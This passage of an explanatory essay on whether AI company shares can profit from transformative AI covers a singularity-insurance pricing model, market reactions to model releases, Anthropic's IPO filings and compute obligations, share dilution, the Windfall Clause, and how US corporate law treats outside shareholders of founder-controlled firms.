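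The two values of Γ come from assuming that AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the first singularity and 32% after it, while total dividends rise by half. AI companies' dividends therefore grow by a factor of (32/15) × 1.5 = 3.2, and other companies' dividends by a factor of (68/85) × 1.5 = 1.2.

After a singularity, the typical investor has half as large a share of an economy that is 1.5 times as big, so their consumption falls by 25%. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is then worth 0.75⁻⁴, or about 3.2 times as much to them as before. AI shares also pay 3.2 times as many dollars, so a singularity with a 1% chance counts about as much in the price as an ordinary year with a 10% chance.

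If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1% and there is no risk of extinction, A is about 0.987 for AI shares and 0.930 for other shares, so the formula gives price-dividend ratios of about 76 and 13. If a singularity were impossible, both ratios would be 9.5.

But the figure of 76 is far too high, because the formula simplifies by treating the price-dividend ratio of AI shares as the same after a singularity as before. This implies that every singularity multiplies AI companies' share of all dividends by 32/15, as the first one does. Their share would then rise from 15% to 32%, 68% and an impossible 146%. In the model itself, it rises from 15% to 32%, 46% and 56%, so each singularity benefits AI shares less than the one before.

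Chen also reports exact ratios, which a computer finds by working backwards from a distant future in which AI companies pay nearly all dividends:

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio ÷ other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 13.8 | 10.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
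| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

At a 1% chance of a singularity, AI shares cost about twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares, not almost six times as much. The price-dividend ratio of AI shares falls from 26.5 to about 19.5 after the first singularity and keeps falling towards 15. The shortcut makes no difference for other shares, because every singularity has the same effect on their dividends. Extinction risk narrows the gap between the two ratios, because shareholders who die can't benefit from the insurance that AI shares provide.

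### What the insurance costs

The exact ratios also determine what AI shares earn on average. With a 1% chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, the returns over the next year work out as follows:

| | No singularity | Singularity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 5.8% | 152% | 7.3% |
| Other shares | 9.7% | 32% | 9.9% |

In this model, AI shares are expensive because investors want protection against a singularity, even though everyone correctly puts the chance of one at only 1% a year. Investors pay for that insurance by earning 2.6 percentage points a year less than they would on other shares. At these prices, someone who doesn't need the protection would do better with other shares, unless they think the chance of a singularity in the coming year is above about 3%, three times everyone else's estimate.

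The insurance also works only if AI companies pay out much more after a singularity, as the model assumes. If their dividends only kept pace with the economy, their price-dividend ratio would be about 15 instead of 26.5. An investor who suspects that a controller would keep the money after a singularity has much less reason to pay extra for the shares.

It is unclear how well the model describes the actual market. It implies a riskless real interest rate of about 10%, more than three times the actual yield on inflation-protected bonds, and its price-dividend ratios are very low. By comparison, Nvidia's shares cost about 150 times their yearly dividend, or about 32 times yearly dividends and buybacks combined if buybacks continue at last quarter's pace. The model's comparison of AI shares with other shares is therefore more useful than its valuation of either. Chen's evidence for an insurance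 premium is also thin. It is mainly that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since 2015. Chen acknowledges that faster earnings growth could explain much of this difference.

The premium might also be shrinking. In the model, it mostly disappears if investors can buy the private stakes, and this year's listings of SpaceX and Anthropic have put some of those stakes on sale. But founders still hold large stakes, and investors can't buy shares in companies that don't exist yet.

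Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface, most of an appendix, an outline and a set of tests for *Hedging the Singularity*. AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the rest. In the preface, Chen says that Proposition 3 is false as written. The proposition is about investors who would rather block AI than face a loss they can't insure against, even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Chen takes the blame for leaving extinction risk in that part of the outline, and notes that the agents assigned to find mistakes missed this one. The proposition holds without extinction risk, and the prices don't depend on the proposition. Solving the pricing equations again gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

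### Comparing one share with another

A commenter whose earlier tweet the appendix had criticised agreed with nearly all its arguments but thought its conclusion went too far. The commenter argued that transformative AI might raise or lower share prices in general, but should raise the prices of some companies relative to others, especially chip makers. Most chip makers are listed, start-ups can't easily replace them, and they sell to whichever developer is winning. The commenter added that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year, roughly the return that Chow and colleagues had calculated a successful bet on interest rates might earn over the long term.

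A reader of *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, the LessWrong copy of an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, gave a reason to trust relative share prices more than interest rates. Traders can profit from correcting the price of a share that is too cheap compared with another, but they have no financial incentive to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

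The commenter was right about chip makers' profits. Nvidia has since reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier. But those profits come from a data centre boom, which only requires AI to be useful enough to pay for the chips.

Comparing shares doesn't fully remove the effect of discount rates either. The hypothetical developer above, which gets most of its value from dividends more than ten years away, loses about 30% of its value when the discount rate rises from 10% to 12%, compared with 17% for a company that pays the same dividend every year. If investors came to expect faster growth and discount rates rose, an AI developer's shares could underperform a soap maker's even though the developer's prospects had improved.

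### How shares react to AI news

Share price falls at companies that AI might replace are easier to interpret than rises at AI companies. In February 2026, shares in software, financial services and asset management companies lost $285 billion after Anthropic announced a new automation tool, according to Caproasia. A higher discount rate would have hurt most other companies too, so investors probably expected AI to take business from these companies.

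*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined a similar case with 31 companies. Over three days around 24 February, shares in companies that make money from maintaining and modernising old software did about 2.6 percentage points worse than the comparison would predict. The result is based on only eight companies and falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The paper takes this as a sign that investors were distinguishing between business models rather than selling everything that AI might affect.

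Investors also seem to care about how many companies can supply good AI. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compared market reactions to two open Chinese models, R1, released in January 2025, and the later Kimi K3. Share prices fell most at AI developers that compete directly with such models and have no equally strong other business. Shares in Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, which own large AI laboratories but also have other large businesses, didn't fall significantly. A capable new model is a sign of progress in AI but also hurts rival developers, so a fall in their shares doesn't show that investors expect less from AI.

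Evidence from larger numbers of releases is mixed. Andrews and Farboodi examined how the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price moved around the same 30 releases they used for bonds. Apart from short stretches early in the window, neither moved more than it would around random dates. This was true both of releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner and of those that made them expect it later.

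Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, did find a reaction to releases by leading AI developers when they compared shares with each other. They measured weekly growth in AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They then calculated how closely each company's shares had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks. In the five trading days after a release, the fifth of companies whose shares had followed it most closely beat the fifth whose shares had followed it least by 1.7%. After adjustment for standard risk factors, the gap was 0.9% and only weakly significant.

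The top fifth also beat the bottom fifth by an average of 0.6% a week between March 2024 and March 2026, or more than 30 percentage points a year. Excluding weeks with a leading developer's release, the gap was still about 0.34% a week.

The technology sector's average exposure was close to zero, the chip maker AMD was among the most negatively exposed large companies, and AppLovin, which sells advertising software, was the most positively exposed, so these aren't "AI shares" in the usual sense. Chip shares account for part of the gap. When Borri and colleagues controlled for chip shares and standard risk factors, the gap fell to 0.26% a week and was no longer statistically significant.

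Even so, the result seems to conflict with Chen's theory, in which the shares that do best when AI advances should earn less than others. Borri and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI may be a risk for which investors want higher returns, rather than a form of insurance. They also suggest that investors kept revising their views about which companies AI would help.

The second suggestion is compatible with Chen's model. In the model, if investors raise their estimate of the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.5% to 1%, the price-dividend ratio of AI shares rises from 15.5 to 26.5. Holders gain 71%, against 20% on other shares, while new buyers' expected return falls. So if AI kept beating expectations for two years, shares exposed to it would do very well over that period, even if investors had bought them as insurance. The gap outside release weeks counts somewhat against this explanation,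 but investors also learn about AI from earnings reports, leaks and their own use of it. Two years of data can't show which explanation is right. If exposure to AI is a risk that investors are paid to take, people who buy now should earn high returns on average, but if past gains came from surprises, high returns will continue only if AI keeps beating expectations.

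## How a developer's income reaches, or fails to reach, its shareholders

Shareholders are paid last, so even a developer whose AI improves quickly may have little left for them. Competition may force it to charge little more than its costs, and its managers may spend whatever profit remains on growth.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. It spent $2.4 billion of that on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing power to develop future models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). After its other costs, it made an operating loss of $693 million (The Register, cited in Tsai 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). It still took in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent (calculated by Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), partly because some of its costs, such as paying staff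 in shares, use no cash.

Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers. It could therefore have made a large profit by stopping its research, but only until its rivals had better models.

### Rivals and falling prices

A product can be very valuable without making its sellers rich. People can't live without water, but a company that sells it can't charge much more than its costs if a nearby company sells the same water.

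AI that improves itself might erode developers' profits. Developers already use similar chips and train on much the same public data, so their models differ largely because their researchers have found different methods. If AI takes over the research, each developer's AI may find methods that work about equally well. The developers would then be selling nearly the same product, and could undercut one another to win customers until prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Most of the gains would go to customers and to the owners of whatever stayed scarce, such as chips, land or electricity.

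Prices that low probably couldn't last if every developer had to recover its research costs. Some would give up, and the survivors could charge more. But investors would then earn only an ordinary return, and some companies don't need to earn money directly from their models. Amazon, for example, releases an open model and also rents out the computers that run such models.

Open-weight models limit what developers of closed models can charge. Once one is as good as a closed model, any cloud company can sell access to it without having paid for the research. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was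 177 days behind.

A short lead can still pay for itself. Take a developer that spends $10 billion on a model and earns $4 billion a month above its running costs until someone matches it. With a lead of three months it makes $2 billion, and with six months it makes $14 billion. With two months it loses $2 billion. (These numbers are invented, and real customers don't all leave on the day a rival catches up.)

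Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) points out that this exposes Anthropic directly to falling prices. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth at "only" 45% over the three months and blamed this partly on models that users disliked, while OpenAI's latest model was impressive.

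### Whether a lead could last

Raschka's figures may understate how secure the leaders are. Developers may have had equally good private models well before they released anything, which would make the true lag longer. Open models also seem to do better on well-known tests than on unfamiliar ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private.

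Customers also pay extra for the best model even when a slightly worse one is much cheaper. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. Mozilla campaigns for open software and presents this as a success for open models, but it also shows that the closed leader could still charge more. The newsletter Interconnects argues that open models are in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

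The most ambitious argument that a developer's profits will last relies on AI improving itself, as does the argument that they won't. Anthropic's plan, as Mowshowitz reads it, is to have AI improve AI before its rivals do. Suppose two developers are three months apart, and each finds that its research goes ten times faster once its AI reaches a certain level. The follower is still three months behind, but in three months the leader now makes as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years. The leader's model might be so much better that customers would pay almost anything for it. The leader could also keep the model to itself and use it to design drugs or run businesses that compete with its former customers.

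But the follower reaches the same point three months later. If progress eventually slows, the two end up with similar models again, and prices fall. For its profits to last, the leader has to use its head start either to get something its rivals can't copy, such as most of the world's computing power, or to slow them down.

Leads show little sign so far of getting longer. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out this November. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. AI already does some of the research at leading developers, so if it gave them a growing advantage, the lag should have started to widen. That could still happen if AI takes over most of the research.

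### Suppliers and lenders

Customers' payments go first to the companies that provide the computing power. Readers of Anthropic's filings have arrived at very different totals for what it has promised them:

- Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases.
- Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel.
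- Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.
- The amended filing of 10 November gives $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

The last figure is the newest and broadest, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives about the same total from the final prospectus. Most of the total is for computing power and supporting infrastructure.

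Of that sum, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, which wouldn't quite cover these payments, let alone salaries. It has plenty of cash for now, with $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and about $117 billion more from selling shares in November. But it expects $451.6 billion of the obligations to arise before the end of 2030, which leaves about $117 billion a year from October 2027. Paying for that with shareholders' money would take another sale of November's size every year, so Anthropic needs its revenue to grow.

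Customers have promised Anthropic far less, with contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue at the end of June. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company has to reserve capacity years before it knows what demand will be, and that it plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

Fixed payments magnify both gains and losses for shareholders. If a developer has revenue of $200 billion a year, owes $120 billion for computing power and spends $40 billion on everything else, its profit is $40 billion. A 20% drop in revenue from falling prices would wipe out that profit, while a 20% rise in revenue would double it.

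Some of these obligations are easier to end than others. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Other obligations are closer to debt. Cape Fear Advisors describes one arrangement in which a separate company borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt. The trade site Forkast puts the total debt behind Anthropic's chip leases of this kind at $71 billion. The loans don't appear as debt on Anthropic's balance sheet, but that makes little difference to its shareholders, because they can't expect a dividend if the company falls behind on its rent.

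#### Suppliers that own shares

Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. After the November sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of its stock and Google 13.4%, not counting the extra shares that the banks bought. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC bought $26 billion of shares in the private placement, and five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity. Some of the money may return to the companies that invested it. Google, for example, paid about $10 billion for new shares, and Anthropic pays Google for computing power.

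A supplier that owns shares can profit from spending that hurts other shareholders. If Anthropic spends $1 billion on Google's computers instead of paying it out as a dividend, Google loses $134 million in dividends and gains $1 billion in sales. If providing the computers costs Google $700 million, it gains $166 million overall, even if Anthropic didn't need them, while an ordinary shareholder just loses the dividend.

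These suppliers can't vote for such spending because they hold Class N stock. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that this stock has no vote except where the law requires one. The suppliers' contracts do give them other rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw on their financing. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure Anthropic.

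The cloud companies' shareholders are also waiting for returns. Alphabet's record capital spending pushed its free cash flow below zero in the third quarter, which means that much of what its customers pay goes to builders and chip makers. If AI developers couldn't honour their contracts, the cloud companies would own data centres without enough customers.

### New shares

A developer that can't meet its costs from revenue can sell more shares. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, and one investor owns 1% of it. The company sells new shares equal to 20% of those that exist, does so three times, gets a fair price each time and spends the money on things worth what they cost:

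| | Value of the company | Investor's percentage | Value of the investor's shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 billion | 1% | $1 billion |
| After one sale | $120 billion | 0.83% | $1 billion |
| After two sales | $144 billion | 0.69% | $1 billion |
| After three sales | $172.8 billion | 0.58% | $1 billion |

The investor's stake falls from 1% to 1% ÷ 1.2³, or about 0.58%. They lose no money, because they own a smaller part of a more valuable company, but they have less say in it if each share has one vote.

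If the company sold each batch of shares for 40% less than they were worth, the investor's holding would end up at about $813 million. If it sold them at a fair price but spent half the money it raised on data centres nobody needed, the holding would end up at about $770 million.

Anthropic announced that it issued 956 million shares in its public offering. It issued another 147 million when the banks used their option to buy more. If the private buyers also paid $83 a share, they got about 313 million. Together, these shares make up roughly 8% of the company, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. A shareholder who owned 1% just before these sales would now own about 0.92%.

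Existing shareholders had already given up much more to lenders. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment for its convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. As the company's valuation soared, the shares it had promised the noteholders became much more valuable. This was a real cost to the other shareholders, since the noteholders received part of the gain from Anthropic's success. Commentators mostly dismissed the loss because no cash left the company.

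### Waiting for a dividend

Shareholders may want a growing company to keep its profits rather than pay dividends. If the company can earn 20% a year by investing in its own business, a dollar it reinvests grows to $6.19 in ten years. A shareholder who received that dollar as a dividend and earned 10% a year elsewhere would have only $2.59, and less after the tax usually owed on the dividend.

Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends soon, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026), which relays a post by the prediction market Kalshi about the filing. Mowshowitz's review discusses this under the heading "There Will Be No Dividends".

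Until that changes, shareholders can get cash only by selling their shares to someone else at the market price. On their second day of trading, Anthropic's shares fell almost to the offer price before closing at $88.91, about 8.5% below the first day's close.

Shareholders commonly rely on selling their shares for a return, and this often works. Alphabet paid its first dividend in 2024, twenty years after it went public, and people who sold long before then made a great deal of money. Their buyers paid because they expected the company to eventually run out of better uses for its cash than paying shareholders. A developer of transformative AI might not reach that point for a very long time. If each new generation of AI makes the next investment more profitable, reinvesting remains the right decision each year, and shareholders get richer on paper without receiving any cash. Separately, the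 people in charge might choose not to pay shareholders once they no longer need investors.

### Taxes, takeovers and the Pentagon

The US government takes 21% of a company's taxable profit. If the company pays the rest as a dividend, a shareholder in the top bracket owes up to 23.8% of that, so $100 of profit becomes about $60. Transformative AI might push these rates up. Governments raise much of their money by taxing wages, and if AI replaced most workers, AI companies' profits would be an obvious alternative source of revenue.

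A government could also take over the company, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish thought extremely plausible for a developer of transformative AI. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, but the dispute over what such a company was worth could be enormous. In the earlier example, investors see a 90% chance that Anthropic will be worth $1 trillion in 2036 and a 10% chance that it will be worth $30 trillion. If they expected the government to take it over in the second case and pay $5 trillion, they would value it at about $540 billion today instead of $1.5 trillion. The prospect of a takeover would cut the current price by almost two-thirds, even though owners would profit greatly if it happened.

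The American government has already interfered with Anthropic's business in a smaller way. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but its terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed from military systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

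Reports differ on whether Anthropic won or lost in court because it won one case and lost another. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, including by contractors. Anthropic said it was considering further review (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

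The lost contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Losing contractors' business probably cost more, but revenue was still about thirteen times as high as in the same period of 2025. Shareholders have more reason to worry about how quickly the government acted. Anthropic received the email notifying it of the designation eight days after Hegseth's demand on 24 February. The government would have much more reason to insist on its terms if the technology were transformative.

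### The Windfall Clause

A company can also promise part of its profits to the public. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a binding pledge to donate a share of any extreme profits to benefit humanity. OpenAI's original caps on its investors' returns had a similar aim.

The pledge depends on a company's yearly profit as a percentage of world output. The proposal's example works like tax brackets, with each rate applying only to the profit within its band. The dollar amounts here assume world output of about $120 trillion a year:

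| Profit as a percentage of world output | In dollars | Share of profit in this band that goes to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

Under the clause, Nvidia would owe about $1.4 billion on annual profit of $261 billion, its latest quarterly pace. A company that made $6 trillion would owe about $971 billion, or 16% of its profit. If Anthropic made $156 billion in 2036, which might justify its offer price, it would owe nothing, because the first threshold would probably have risen to nearly $200 billion by then. The clause therefore costs little to shareholders who hope for a company like Microsoft, but a lot to those who are investing in the hope of transformative AI.

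Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether directors may promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits, since they would be giving away shareholders' money. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they probably may. American law allows corporations to make charitable gifts, and courts rarely overrule directors who make an informed decision in good faith and have no personal stake in it. The company also gets something in return, such as goodwill from governments, the public and the researchers it wants to hire. The promise's expected cost is low when directors make it, because profits on that scale are unlikely.

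The size of the pledge is the main difficulty. In *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* (1969), a Delaware court used the limit on tax-deductible corporate donations as a guide to whether a company's gift was reasonable. That limit is now 10% of taxable income, well below the 16% in the example. Defenders can reply that the clause is part of a bargain rather than a simple gift, and that a court should judge it by what directors knew when they signed. On that view, a company that signs while enormous profits are still remote has a stronger defense than one that waits until its AI is nearly finished.

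Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic have a stronger case, because the law already requires them to weigh other people's interests against those of shareholders. The cost falls mainly on people who own shares when a company signs, because later buyers can pay less for theirs.

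## What the law gives outside shareholders when someone else controls the firm

Outside shareholders who dislike what a controller does with the company's money can vote against it, sell their shares or sue, but none of these options gives them a general right to be paid. Courts scrutinize a controller who sends the company's money to himself, but they rarely interfere when he spends it badly or refuses to pay it out.

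The rules come from the state where a company is incorporated, wherever its offices are. Meta, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, while SpaceX and Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Both states rewrote parts of their corporate law in 2025, mostly to benefit directors and controllers.

### How a small stake carries most of the votes

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder owns 100 of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns the other 900, with one vote each. The founder gets 10% of the profits but has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 53%.

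More generally, if the founder's shares have k votes each, other shares have one, and the founder holds a fraction α of all shares, the founder has a majority of votes when kα > 1 − α, or α > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares. If the company also issues shares with no votes, there is no minimum fraction.

If a founder with 10% of the profits spends $1 billion of the company's money on a project that returns nothing, he loses $100 million and the other shareholders lose $900 million. He may still go ahead if the fame or enjoyment is worth more than $100 million to him.

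Deals with his other businesses are even more tempting. Suppose he owns 10% of the company, and it pays $1 billion for equipment worth $600 million to a firm he owns outright. The company loses $400 million and his firm gains the same amount. The loss costs him $40 million as a shareholder, so he gains $360 million overall. If he owned 46% of the company, he would still gain $216 million.

The founders of three listed AI developers have these stakes:

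| Company | Controller | Part of all shares | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 13% | 60.6% |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | About 6%, plus some non-voting shares | Just over 50% |
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | About 46% | 84.4% |

The Alphabet figures date from early 2025. Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of the votes alone, so each needs the other to control the company. Musk's 84.4% of the votes includes those from 350 million Class B shares he has options to buy. Without them, his share would be almost one percentage point lower.

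Meta (2026) pays the same quarterly dividend, 52.5 cents in June, on its one-vote Class A shares and its ten-vote Class B shares. At its annual meeting in May, Meta counted 1.76 billion Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares. The Class B shares were 16% of those represented and had 66% of the votes. (Zuckerberg's 13% is an estimate from the same count.)

Musk's position at SpaceX is stronger than the table suggests. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a June 2026 version of its prospectus, he can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he has been awarded but hasn't yet earned. They carry about a fifth of all the votes in SpaceX. He earns a billion of them in stages as the company's market value rises to $7.5 trillion, and only if a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. The rest depend on its market value and on data centres in space.

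Class B holders also elect 51% of SpaceX's directors as long as any Class B shares exist. People other than Musk own about 384 million of these shares. If they kept them, Musk could reduce his own holding to slightly more than that, or about 3% of the company, and still choose most of the board.

The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, objected before the listing that buyers would have "little or no voice" in how SpaceX is run. There is some evidence that such arrangements cost shareholders money. In a 2010 study of American companies with two share classes, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found that companies were worth more when insiders had larger cash-flow rights and less when insiders had more votes. The comparison is imperfect because founders of unusual companies can demand unusual terms. A founder whom nobody can fire can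 also wait many years for an investment to pay off, and the outside shareholders of Alphabet and Meta have done very well.

### Voting and selling

When a controller holds a majority of the votes, outside shareholders' votes are mostly a protest. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* reproduces a 2026 proposal for Meta's shareholders to ask the board to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. Such a proposal would have received 34% of the vote at the May meeting if every Class A share had backed it and every Class B share had opposed it.

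SpaceX shareholders will struggle to get a proposal onto the ballot. The company requires them to hold 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, for at least six months. They must also solicit support from holders of 67% of the votes. The shareholders other than Musk together hold only about 16%, so nobody can meet this condition without asking Musk.

Shareholders normally vote on a merger, but directors can sometimes avoid the vote and achieve much the same result by licensing the company's technology to the buyer and letting the buyer hire its engineers. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* describes a Delaware lawsuit in which two former shareholders of Groq, an AI chip company, allege that its directors handed its technology and staff to Nvidia for about $20 billion without a shareholder vote or a proper search for the best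 price. This gap in shareholder protection is serious for investors in AI developers because the value of these companies lies largely in their models and researchers.

Selling is easier, but the share price already reflects what other investors think of the controller. Selling does put some pressure on a controller who wants to raise money or pay staff in shares, since a low price makes both more expensive.

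Shareholders whom a merger forces out can sometimes ask a court for an appraisal, in which a judge decides what their shares were worth and the company pays them that amount in cash. Appraisal does not help shareholders who are waiting for a dividend, and in Delaware it is generally unavailable to holders of listed shares who receive other listed shares in the merger. The court can also award less than the merger price. When Hewlett-Packard bought Aruba Networks for $24.67 a share, some holders sought appraisal instead, and in 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court awarded them $19.10. The award was lower because the law excludes gains that come from the merger itself.

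### What directors and controllers owe

Directors and controllers have a fiduciary duty to the company and its shareholders. This legal duty requires them to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty).

Courts apply the duty of care leniently. Under the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors acted in good faith and on adequate information, and won't overrule a decision just because it lost money. The rule exists because judges aren't experts in running companies, and because directors who had to pay for every failed project would avoid risky ones that shareholders want them to take. An AI developer that spends $50 billion training a disappointing model has therefore probably not broken the law.

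Courts usually leave dividend decisions to the board. The famous exception is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford owned 58% of a company with far more cash than it needed. He stopped paying special dividends and made clear that he wanted to share the gains with workers and car buyers. The Dodge brothers, who owned 10%, sued. The court ordered a dividend of about $19 million but refused to stop Ford from building a huge new plant.

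A controller who explained that he needed the money to expand would probably have won. Delaware courts require fraud or a gross abuse of discretion before ordering a dividend, and they almost never find either. An AI developer with data centres to build can easily explain why it is keeping its cash.

Courts are much stricter when a controller stands on both sides of a deal. *Sinclair Oil v. Levien*, a 1971 Delaware case, shows the difference. Sinclair owned 97% of a Venezuelan subsidiary and had it pay out $108 million in dividends over seven years, more than it earned. The minority shareholders complained that Sinclair was draining the business. The court deferred to Sinclair on this point because every shareholder had received the same dividend per share.

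But the subsidiary also sold oil to another Sinclair company, which paid late and bought less than it had promised, and Sinclair didn't make that company honour the contract. Here Sinclair was taking a benefit that the minority shareholders didn't share, so it had to prove that its conduct was fair, and it couldn't.

Lawyers now call this test entire fairness. The controller must show that both the price and the process were fair, and the judge examines the evidence instead of presuming good faith. Defendants can rarely get such a case dismissed early, so many settle.

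### Getting a case to court

Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing first need evidence. If the company is incorporated in Delaware, they can inspect its records for a proper purpose, such as investigating a suspicious deal.

If the controller has harmed the company, a shareholder can sue on the company's behalf in a derivative suit. Any money awarded goes to the company, so someone who owns a thousandth of the company gains a thousandth of the award. Before suing, the shareholder must ask the board to sue, or show that at least half the directors couldn't have considered the request impartially.

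This rule ended a shareholder's suit against directors of Facebook, now Meta. In 2016 the company proposed new non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg sell stock and keep control. Shareholders sued, and the company dropped the plan in 2017, just before the trial. It had already spent more than $20 million on its defence, and it later paid over $68 million to the shareholders' lawyers. Another shareholder then sued to make Zuckerberg and other directors repay these costs. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of that suit in 2021 because the shareholder hadn't first asked the board to sue, and enough directors were independent to consider such a request.

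Shareholders can sue for themselves if the harm falls on them directly, for example if their votes are weakened. They usually do so in a class action, in which a few shareholders represent everyone in the same position, because hardly anyone would pay for a major lawsuit alone over a few thousand dollars.

Federal law lets investors sue over false or misleading statements that cost them money. In one such case, a jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter shareholders by casting doubt on his 2022 agreement to buy the company for $44 billion. A judge has since trimmed the verdict but refused to give him a new trial, according to Law360's *Musk Loses New Trial Bid In Twitter Investor Fraud Suit*.

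Fraud suits protect investors from deception, not from bad treatment that a company disclosed in advance. SpaceX told investors that it doesn't plan to pay dividends and that Musk's interests may conflict with theirs, so they can't easily argue later that it misled them about either.

### Delaware's Senate Bill 21

In 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled, in a case about the dating company Match Group, that a controller who wanted to avoid the fairness test for a deal needed approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the outside shareholders.

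Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, made either approval enough for most deals. A controller needs both only when he takes the company private. Satisfying the rule gives him a legal "safe harbour", which according to Skadden (2026) protects him from damages and from court orders that would undo the deal.

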